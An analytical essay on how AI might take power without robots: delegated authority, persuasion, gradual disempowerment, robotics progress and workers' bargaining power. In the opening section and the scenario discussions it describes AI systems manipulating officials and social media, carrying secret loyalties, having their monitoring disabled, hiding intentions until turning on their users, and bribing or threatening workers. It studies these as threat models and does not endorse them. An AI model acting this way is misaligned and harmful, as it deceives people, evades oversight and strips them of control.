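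*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), the most detailed story about delegated authority, has a human villain. It borrows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and a very fast timeline from *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to an AI model that never refuses a request, and he orders it to train a secret loyalty to him into the company's next models. The company's monitoring would catch this, so he tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he needs to switch the monitoring off.

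Each model then passes the loyalty on to its successor. When the government creates a committee to oversee OpenBrain, the AI talks its members out of grabbing more power for themselves. It helps persuade the government to give OpenBrain the computers of rival AI companies. It soon advises almost everyone with any ambition, but it gives the chief executive better advice and quietly promotes flattering stories about him on social media. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to him, until he makes the real decisions and the president's role is only ceremonial.

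The chief executive in the story can succeed only if developers can give an AI the goals they want, nobody else can check what those goals are, and one company is well ahead of its rivals. Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the story, put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over.

In the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader doubted that subtle manipulation could achieve so much. Assuming an AI somewhat worse at politics than the one in the story, the reader guessed that such methods would multiply the odds of success by ten at most, which would raise odds of one in a thousand to only one in a hundred. The reader had low confidence in this view and admitted to not knowing how much a change to a social media algorithm can shift political power.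 Nobody else seems to know either, so the 2% to 20% range is best read as guesses by a group of informed people.

The chief executive in Kastner's story is human, but the story is also relevant to AI takeover. Kastner points out that an AI that served the executive loyally would look basically the same from the outside as one that was using him and planned to turn on him later.

### Which scenarios avoid force to the end

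In all of these scenarios, people do the physical work at first, but in most of them the AI does not rely on people to the end. Karnofsky says that by "defeat" he does not mean that AI might "subtly manipulate us". His AI systems recruit allies and rent servers so that they can later build robots and drones, develop biological weapons, or disable other people's equipment by hacking. He therefore gives good reasons to think that an AI could begin a takeover without robots, but no reason to think that it could complete one without force.

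Slow progress in robotics would hinder some of his endings more than others. It could delay a drone army for decades but would do little to stop an engineered virus. But an AI that still needed people to repair its power lines would be foolish to release such a virus unless it could protect them from it.

In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says that many humans would line up to work for an AI, but that it would find them "glacially slow" and would want fast, reliable infrastructure of its own. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of an AI called Sable. That story includes a global pandemic, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it isn't an example of a takeover without force either.

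The AI in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also wants to get rid of the humans eventually. Its dictators order their subjects to build whatever the military needs, and it then discards the people who helped it. A reader asked what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade anyone but couldn't run civilisation without humans. Another replied that it would convince everybody that AI was safe, speed up the arrival of robots, and then take over. But an AI that could get the whole world to build robots for it would arguably be in control before they were built.

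The two remaining cases are Kokotajlo's persuaded armies and Kastner's chief executive. Kokotajlo's conquest involves a lot of force, but human soldiers supply it, so it could still count as a non-physical route as long as the AI commands no weapons itself. But he sketched the idea in a few sentences and didn't explain how the AI would win over the first army.

Kastner's story has no fighting. The AI has left hidden flaws in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, and the chief executive could probably use them to stage a military coup, but he doesn't. Kastner thinks a coup would cause much unnecessary turmoil even with a superintelligence behind it. Without these weapons and the robot factories running in the background, the chief executive would lose the option of a coup and some of the popularity that comes with new products. But most of the plot would still work, because speeches, elections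 and appointments don't need robots, and a human army would still obey the president he controls. If the AI were secretly using him, this would be a takeover through persuasion and delegated authority, at least until it turned on him.

It is harder to explain why such a takeover would last. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument for each step between handing over authority and losing it permanently. Weapons are a simple explanation for why people couldn't take power back, which may be why so many of these scenarios end with weapons. In Karnofsky's scenario, for example, the AI headquarters is dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it.

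A scenario without weapons needs another explanation for how the AI keeps its position. In Kastner's scenario, the officials who might remove the chief executive are loyal to him. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, will oppose going back. He added that such a system "could clearly stop you", which may imply force. Loyal officials and a lack of alternatives could plausibly protect an AI's position for some years, but it is much less clear that they could do so permanently, since officials change sides and people can relearn jobs.

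## The view that robots decide when humans become dispensable, not when they lose control

An AI could take control of a country and still need human electricians twenty years later. Ajeya Cotra thinks something like this is plausible for the whole world, so she distinguishes when AI could survive without people from when people lose control. If she is right, slow progress in robotics makes AI depend on people for longer but may do little to prevent a takeover.

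### Surviving without people

Cotra proposed the milestone of self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, partly because she thought the term AGI had become too vague to be worth arguing about. An AI population is self-sufficient by her definition if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep copying itself indefinitely with the chips, factories, power stations and robots it already had.

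To do without humans, AI systems would first need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips, and to replace both as they wore out. To grow, the AI systems could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but those savings would run out. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, they would also need inventions to replace materials and energy sources that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves from geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

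The robots have to be in place already. If people were still running the power stations when they died, an AI that knew how to do the work might not manage to build robots before the electricity failed, though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way out. She likes that her milestone depends on what companies have actually installed, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of becoming able to.

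An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. This gives it a motive to keep people alive, but only if it wants to keep running and understands what it depends on. A less competent AI could still make a fatal mistake, and so could a terrorist using one. But for an AI that plans ahead, the lack of robots is a strong reason not to exterminate people, and this is probably the strongest reassurance that slow robotics offers.

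Even a self-sufficient AI might lose a great deal if people died. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages of automation by what would happen to an industry's output if its human workers vanished. In farming today, output would fall by 100%, because the tractors would sit idle. An industry reaches "adequacy" when the machines could produce at least something by themselves, "parity" when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner now adds nothing to a strong program.

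Bare self-sufficiency roughly means reaching adequacy in the industries that produce AI. An AI at that stage could outlive humanity but might struggle for years, so it would still have a selfish reason to keep people around. Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by the time AI reaches supremacy, and she thinks AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to. She doesn't say they would have to wait that long.

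### Control while people still do the work

Cotra devotes one sentence of her January post to the claim that AI could keep robust control while depending on people for key physical tasks, and she gives no scenario for it. Still, the idea isn't strange, since kings have ruled for decades over the peasants who grew their food. Kings also had soldiers who depended on the same food and could turn on them, and they usually survived that risk too.

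In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that AI systems better than any human expert at remote work could probably use human labour to build robot bodies for themselves. She expects this to be a goal whether AI has already taken over or people are still in charge.

Cotra and Lee nearly agree about the period before those robots exist. Lee made his concession about willing people with cameras and earpieces when Cotra asked about a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which people with no special skills keep an AI population going. He agreed that this milestone would come much earlier.

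This concedes a lot, because one of Lee's best arguments is that chip factories depend on thousands of engineers whose know-how nobody has written down. In the society with earpieces, the AI has the know-how and people supply only their hands and eyes. The AI would still need many people, but it could train a replacement for any of them in an afternoon.

Lee doubts that people would accept this arrangement. He is surely right that people would refuse if a government announced that everyone must wear an earpiece and obey a computer. But the arrangement could begin without any such announcement. A hospital might give its porters earpieces so that they waste less time looking for patients, and a mine might do the same to prevent accidents. The porters and miners would judge the earpieces by how they affected their working day, and nobody would ask them whether they wanted an AI to run society.

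### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how a society could drift into this without any AI having to plot against anyone. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems can work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

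People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, such as coffee, so companies produce coffee. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70%. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and companies serve whoever has the money instead. Firms that insist on human oversight will also lose business to firms that don't.

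Labour's share has been less steady on other measures. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official US figures showing a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It also argues that more automation could cut the share further while raising average wages. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this combination, which they call relative disempowerment. People get richer, so they see little to complain about, while a growing part of the economy does not involve them.

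The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems can write songs, invent ideologies and pass them to one another. A belief could therefore keep spreading even if it harmed every person who held it.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their money. They also think that repairing one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy goods again, but they rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

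### How much of this needs robots

Kulveit and colleagues count both manual and mental work as labour, but they write mostly about AI replacing people's thinking. In his one-paragraph summary of the argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says that the trouble starts "when human cognition ceases to be useful", which leaves out people whose manual work is still useful.

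Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what might happen to their pay. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find it harder to walk and grasp things than to do mathematics. In Bara's example, an economy's output Y depends equally on cognitive work C and physical work P:

Y = C^0.5 × P^0.5

In this model, if AI makes cognitive work 100 times as plentiful and the amount of physical work stays the same, output rises tenfold. Physical workers receive half of all income, so their pay rises tenfold too. Their share falls to zero only when machines can do the physical work as well.

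Bara assumed the figure of one half for illustration, and a different formula could give a very different share. His dates are even less reliable. He has AI automating cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, but he seems to have mixed up his units. He cites an estimate of 10^22 operations per second for the world's AI computing capacity and then uses 10^22 per year. With that corrected and everything else unchanged, machines would take over physical work in about six years and would already be doing all the cognitive work, which they aren't. The result about income shares still holds because it doesn't depend on the dates.

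Slow robotics could protect wages, perhaps very well, but the protection may not last. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that high wages are an incentive to automate. If a plumber's pay goes up tenfold, so does the amount a company would save with a robot plumber. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share will probably approach zero eventually, and that even if it doesn't, the remaining wages might go to a few star entertainers.

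People can also be well paid without having much say in their society. A country full of rich plumbers would have plenty of consumers for companies to please and taxpayers for the government to worry about, so two important parts of the mechanism would stall. But even without robots, AI systems could still decide where companies invest, draft laws, judge court cases and produce most of what people watch.

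*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people's values could lose influence even over work that people still do. Workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI acting alone. Those teams will win business if they are more efficient, even if their output reflects human values less well. Lee's workers with earpieces would be an extreme case of such a team.

Robots matter much more for the use of force. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Autonomous weapons would remove this check. Without them, a state run largely by AI would still have to keep its soldiers reasonably happy. Surveillance software could help it spot disloyal soldiers or break up a protest before it grew, but the state would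 still need human police to make arrests.

### Would everyone lose control?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, isn't convinced that all humans would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, he accepts that human wages may disappear. But the income would then go to the people who own the AI systems, so he expects a small number of humans to end up with power. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them, especially since there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AI developers have solved alignment, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

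Kulveit replied in the comments that holding power formally is different from having it. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a lot of say over customs and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no real say in them. An AI that served a government as an institution might leave its president in a similar position.

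Another commenter thought this example supported the opposite view, because it looks more like an ordinary takeover, in which the other side has an army, than a quiet loss of power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power with those precedents in mind. Charles I's son also regained the throne, so the first loss of power wasn't permanent.

In his notes, Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop selling AI that tells them uncomfortable truths. The leaders he was counting on to see the danger coming then no longer have an adviser who will point it out. He still thought this less likely than an AI deliberately seizing power.

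In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in which every change makes the next one easier and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they think is coming, sometimes before it arrives. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off mass movements, crackdowns or bans, and countries could respond differently.

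This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and they expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. These are good reasons to think that resistance would be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail everywhere. If a few large countries kept people in charge, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered. A forum post, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but they are also less likely to stop their disempowerment.

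### Does a takeover have to be permanent?

After reading the debate between Cotra and Lee, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, "True takeover requires human redundancy." He reasons that the most extreme visions of doom involve an AI that no longer needs people. Progress towards self-sufficient AI therefore also measures how quickly people are losing their leverage in negotiations with it.

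Clark's rule works well for extermination, for the reason Cotra gives. It is less convincing for disempowerment because it assumes that people an AI needs can bargain with it. Medieval lords needed their peasants, yet most peasants had very little say. Modern workers might do better by refusing to work or switching the machines off, but being needed doesn't guarantee that they could.

Clark and Cotra may also mean different things by takeover, a word that Cotra calls confusing. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI systems make every important decision from 2035 and that robots can replace the last human workers in 2060. Cotra could say that AI took over in 2035, if its control was robust. Clark would presumably say 2060. During the 25 years between, people would still repair the power lines that the AI systems relied on, so they could perhaps bring the systems down even though they didn't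 control them.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people still have a realistic way to regain power, and this test helps decide between the two dates. If the workers of 2045 could realistically take power back, humanity has not been disempowered by that year, however little say it has. If they couldn't, humanity was disempowered before the robots arrived, and something other than robots caused it.

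People might lose control without any robots if AI changed what they want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can recognise a lost job or a lost vote, but that culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge a change in culture. If AI slowly altered those preferences, people might never feel that they had lost anything, and so would have no reason to resist. This idea is very hard to test, because almost any sign that people are content could count as evidence for it. Altered preferences can also change again.

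An AI in charge of a human workforce might simply have it build robots. The AI's dependence on people would then be temporary, and slow progress in robotics would give people longer to change their minds. That would help, but it is hard to predict how much from the pace of robotics today, because an AI that ran the economy could decide how much of its resources to devote to robots.

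## How fast robots are improving

Progress in robotics could fairly be called slow until the autumn of 2026, but that description is harder to defend now. The company Playground ranks robot-control programs by how they score against each other on the same tests. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best program's odds of outscoring π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026.

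Most of the jump came from two general-purpose language models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which control a robot by writing code for it. They now rank above every program built specially for robots. The specialised programs are still improving at roughly the old pace.

The odds of beating a two-year-old rival are a poor guide to useful work, though. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees. Playground calculates that another year at the pace since September would raise the success rate to about nine in ten, with each success taking three minutes and costing $12. The older pace would raise the rate to only about a quarter. The recent trend covers only three months and comes mostly from two models, so neither projection deserves much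 confidence.

### Car parts, dishes and laundry

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it considers its most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). DeepMind and Apptronik tested it on Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and packed them into containers in the order the line would need them, succeeding 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had brought large gains and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

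This is better evidence than a demonstration video because the robot was doing real work in a factory. But it was one task, with rigid parts, in a building where engineers try hard to prevent anything unexpected. DeepMind has not disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line moved. At a hypothetical pace of one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to fix them. Longer jobs are harder. If each step of a ten-step repair succeeds 96% of the time, the whole repair succeeds only 66% of the time.

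DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. The success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, and from 0% to 52% for brushing rubbish into a dustpan, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Those are big gains, but the model still failed the dustpan task about half the time, which is too often for a cleaning job.

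Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, all in simulation. Language models controlled a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

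Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. All the models could walk the robot to the right place. But they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them had any laundry in the washing machine at the end.

A simulated robot doesn't wear out, and it does no real damage when it drops a dish. Simulated cloth and water also behave only roughly like real cloth and water, so a model might do better or worse with a physical G1. Neither the factory trial nor the simulation included a task like climbing a pole in a storm to repair a cable.

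### The robots on sale

Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots were nearly four times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. But more than 60% of the robots went to research and education, and fewer than a fifth went into production work.

Annual totals for humanoid robots are still small. In her debate with Lee, Cotra used a figure of 10,000 a year, and Unitree alone shipped more than 5,000 in 2025. Unitree lists its G1 at $13,500, and 1X lists its household robot, NEO, at $20,000. Both prices are below what a factory worker in a rich country earns in a year, so the purchase price probably isn't what keeps humanoids out of factories.

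Running time is a more serious limit. Robozaps' *Apptronik Apollo review* reports that Apollo runs for four hours on a battery pack, which can be changed without shutting the robot down. Two packs would cover a factory shift, but a robot repairing cables on a mountainside would need someone to bring more.

Good figures on repair are much harder to find, though Lee thinks repair matters as much as dexterity. He describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. Robots on sale are far cheaper, and Apollo runs for longer, but it is unclear whether they can go months without a breakdown. Manufacturers tend to advertise how much a robot can lift rather than how often it breaks down.

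### Are the hands or the brains holding robots back?

Lee thinks today's robot bodies fall well short of human ones. Cotra suspects that the software controlling robots is the bigger problem. Which problem is bigger affects how quickly robots can improve, because a software update can improve every robot already built, whereas a better hand has to be designed, tested and manufactured.

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT and the best-known sceptic about robot hands, argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which current training methods leave out. For example, a person picking up an egg feels it start to slip and tightens their grip a little. In the debate, the moderator Clara Collier summarised Brooks as saying that engineers don't have sensors that could record the signals a robot would need to learn from.

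The hardware figures support Brooks. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands described in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* have 17 and 94 sensors. Robot hands are also weak. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, but the Shadow hand, which its makers call the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can lift only 4 kg.

Robots may be able to make up for poor touch with other senses. Self-driving cars, for example, add radar and lasers because they don't see as well as people do with cameras alone. Robots may not even need the extra sensors. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of tasks he thought the robots of the time couldn't do, and the company Physical Intelligence had done most of them within months. He had assumed that putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force.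 But when he visited, he told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company's robots had no such sense and relied on vision. An operator had controlled the robot remotely through each task hundreds of times, and a model had learned from the recordings. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers.

People with no feeling in their fingertips can learn to guide their hands by eye. Others farm and weld with a prosthetic hook that gives them almost no sense of touch. They are slower at some tasks but get a great deal done, which suggests that intelligence can compensate for a limited hand.

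Letting a person drive the robot is a fairly direct way to separate hardware problems from software problems, because the body can do anything the person manages to do with it. With a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset, 1X's NEO has loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry, while the language models in Artificial Analysis's test could hardly load a dishwasher. The comparison is loose because the robots have different hands and only NEO was real. Still, it suggests that software limits light housework more than hardware does.

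Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned how to move. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 simulation called RoboColiseum, in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. The model lifted the pot with both hands once the researchers told it to hold the handles, so the first attempt failed because of where it gripped the pot, not because its fingertips were inadequate.

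Brooks was also doubtful about language models. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." That remark looks wrong now that language models lead Playground's ranking, although all four entered in RoboColiseum did worse than a specialised program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

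His argument about touch holds up better. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in July 2026, DeepMind's previous model could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel. Much repair work also depends on feel. An electrician reaching behind a panel for a connector can't see it, and cables bend in ways that are hard to predict. Hands may therefore remain the obstacle for some of the repairs on Lee's list, although software is probably the main obstacle in kitchens and on factory lines.

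### The forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee bases his forecast on how slowly working robots have spread. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but most people still collect their own lunch. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard.

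These are good reasons to add years to a forecast, though perhaps not forty. Waymo eventually succeeded, and its taxis now carry passengers without drivers in more than ten American cities. Cotra's ten-year estimate also assumes that AI becomes much more intelligent in general while companies automate mines, power stations and chip factories. If AI progress stalled, Lee's examples would be a much better guide.

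Robot makers are more optimistic. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said in August 2026 that robots would be able to follow spoken or written instructions to do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places within two to three years at best and five to ten at worst. Even if he is right, a robot that fails at a fifth of the tasks in a mine is far from able to run it alone.

### If AI designed the robots and ran the factories

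Lee extrapolates from companies run by people, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to change the rate of progress. In September 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, how a company with superintelligent AI might build a robot economy.

The company would first hire millions of people, whom an AI would direct through their phones, like Lee's workers with earpieces. It would also buy car factories and convert them to make robots, since cars and robots need similar parts and materials. The first robots would help build more factories, which would make more robots. Kokotajlo expects AI to learn to control the robots very quickly but thinks making enough of them would take longer.

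There is a decent case that building a robot economy would not require any scientific breakthrough. On a rough classification of US jobs, more than half of the tasks in the industries it would need are either unnecessary or possible from a desk. About a third require moving around and using hands, and half of that manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can rearrange the building to suit the machines. People could do the last few per cent of tasks if robots couldn't. For example, if automation cut the labour needed for each building to a tenth, today's construction workers could put up ten times as many buildings.

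Kokotajlo adds that a robot economy might eventually double in size every few weeks. He points out that grass grows this fast on sunlight and water, so the laws of physics must allow it. But grass doesn't have to make computer chips, and we can infer very little from physical possibility about how soon anyone could build such an economy.

A stronger objection is that new robot hardware has to be tested physically. An article in Inference Magazine argues that an AI can check better software on a computer, but somebody has to make a new artificial skin and use it hard for a month to find out whether it lasts that long. Excellent simulations would reduce the number of prototypes without eliminating them. A reader of the article replied that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so a superhuman AI could operate the robots that already exist. This is a good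 answer for jobs that existing robots can do, but operating them doesn't produce a better hand or a construction robot tough enough for mud and rain.

### Doubling to 100 million

To estimate how long ordinary growth would take, suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids in 2026, the figure Cotra used, and double their output every year. In the nth year after 2026, they make 10,000 × 2^n robots, bringing the total since the start of 2026 to 10,000 × (2^(n+1) − 1).

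| Year | Robots made that year | Total made since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 160,000 | 310,000 |
| 2035 | 5.1 million | 10.2 million |
| 2038 | 41 million | 82 million |
| 2039 | 82 million | 164 million |

The total passes 100 million during 2039, about 13 years after the start. If output instead quadrupled every year, roughly as shipments did in early 2026, it would do so in 2033.

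Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, so 13 years would not surprise him. But he doesn't think that period has begun, because no existing humanoid has the abilities of a human body. In the debate, Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate a steady doubling if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. He accepted that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts, but said that repair would remain a problem.

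Repair could change the answer a lot. If each robot lasted a week and nobody could fix it, keeping 100 million working would take 5.2 billion new robots a year. If output doubled every year, it wouldn't reach that level until 2045.

The calculation also leaves out demand for the robots and the supply of motors and batteries. By 2039, the factories would be making almost as many robots each year as the world now makes cars and trucks. The target of 100 million was chosen for convenience, and the number needed to replace the people who keep AI running could be very different, because a clumsy robot might do a tenth of a person's work and a specialised machine might do ten times as much as a person.

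### What would change their minds

Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She would also like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and of factories' output of humanoid robots. If she is right, machines of some kind should take over a growing share of the work of making chips and electricity. She wants someone to map that work in detail, count how many people AI systems still need, and track that number over time.

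Lee is watching the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. He says a rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take that as evidence that people will keep an essential role.

Robotics has clearly kept advancing since Cotra and Lee spoke, so Cotra has no reason yet to move her forecast later. The jump in shipments is slight evidence against Lee's view, but most of those humanoids went to laboratories and classrooms, where breakdowns are only an inconvenience and an engineer is usually nearby. A chip factory replacing its night shift with robots that can do the repairs would be stronger evidence against him than another hundred thousand robots in universities.

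## Whether people could withhold their labour or switch AI off

Robots are improving quickly, but AI systems will probably need people to repair their power lines for years. This dependence on human physical work gives people bargaining power, or human leverage. Jack Clark's rule about human redundancy assumes that people could use this power.

Withholding labour may not work, because workers who are indispensable together can be replaced one by one. If every electrician in the world stopped work, the data centres would soon lose power, and no employer, human or AI, could replace them all at once. But electricians would rarely all stop together, and if only one stopped, the company would send another.

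### How many people would have to refuse

Suppose an AI needs N workers for some task, and M people can do it. The work goes on as long as N of them are willing, so a strike succeeds only if more than M − N people refuse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI systems need 20 million workers and 50 million people can do the work. To leave the AI systems short of workers, more than 30 million people would have to refuse, which is over 60% of the workforce, spread across many countries and languages. Now suppose the chip industry needs 5,000 of the world's 6,000 specialists in some process. Then 1,001 of them, about one in six, could stop the industry by refusing to work.

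These numbers are minimums. If exactly 1,001 specialists refuse to work, the AI can end the strike by winning back one of them, and it could offer that person a fortune. A strike needs more people than the minimum to survive such offers.

People could lose most of their leverage before anyone thinks of striking and long before AI could do without them, even if robotics makes no progress. In the society Lee and Cotra discussed, AI supplies the know-how through earpieces, so almost any healthy adult could do most of the jobs. If the AI needed 20 million workers and the earpieces raised the number of able workers from 50 million to 2 billion, more than 1.98 billion people, or 99% of them, would have to refuse before it ran short. Better robots would reduce the number of workers it needs. If robots did three quarters of the work, it would need only 5 million people, and more than 45 million of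 the original 50 million would have to refuse.

The formula makes strikes look harder than they are in one respect, because it treats workers as interchangeable. A miner in Chile can't cover for a technician in Taiwan. Each essential job has its own threshold, and strikers have to cross only one. Suppose a single mine supplied most of the world's pure quartz and needed 200 of the 300 people who knew how to run it. Then 101 of them could hold up chip production everywhere once stockpiles ran out, at least until somebody trained replacements.

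### How many workers AI needs

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of workers today. Lee expects the number to stay large because the work is so scattered, and said it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

The arithmetic supports Cotra's worry about the number of workers falling to thousands. If an AI paid each worker $1 million a year to stay loyal, 20 million workers would cost it $20 trillion a year, which nobody could afford, but 5,000 would cost $5 billion, which a large company could afford. The AI could also threaten 5,000 people much more easily than 20 million.

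If the number of workers an AI needed fell to thousands, how much this weakened humanity would depend on which jobs remained. If anyone could do them, an AI that needed 5,000 people would have to recruit only one in every 1.6 million people on Earth, and it surely could. If only 6,000 specialists could do them, those specialists would have a great deal of power, but they would also be obvious targets for bribes and threats.

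Their power might not last long either. Lee argues that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could get by with humanoid robots that broke down once a week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. Lee offers this as a reason to think AI needs far more than a thousand people. But it also suggests that by the time a few thousand workers could make demands of an AI by threatening to stop work, it might be able to replace them with fairly unreliable robots.

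### AI systems that already hire people

Workers also need to know that they are working for an AI before they can strike against it. The best evidence on this comes from RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can advertise jobs, choose applicants and pay them. Software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in February 2026, and Liteplo wrote the code in about a day and a half, according to The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks*.

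If the company's figures are right, an enormous number of people have signed up. Two days after the launch it claimed more than 73,000, although Wilkins, in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, could see only 83 profiles. By December 2026 RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 people but gave no figure for completed jobs. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, but that doesn't show how many jobs were completed.

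Jobs have been much scarcer than workers. Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services for $20 an hour and then cut his rate to $5, but nobody contacted him at either price. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and never heard back. An agent then accepted him almost immediately for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, but the job turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up.

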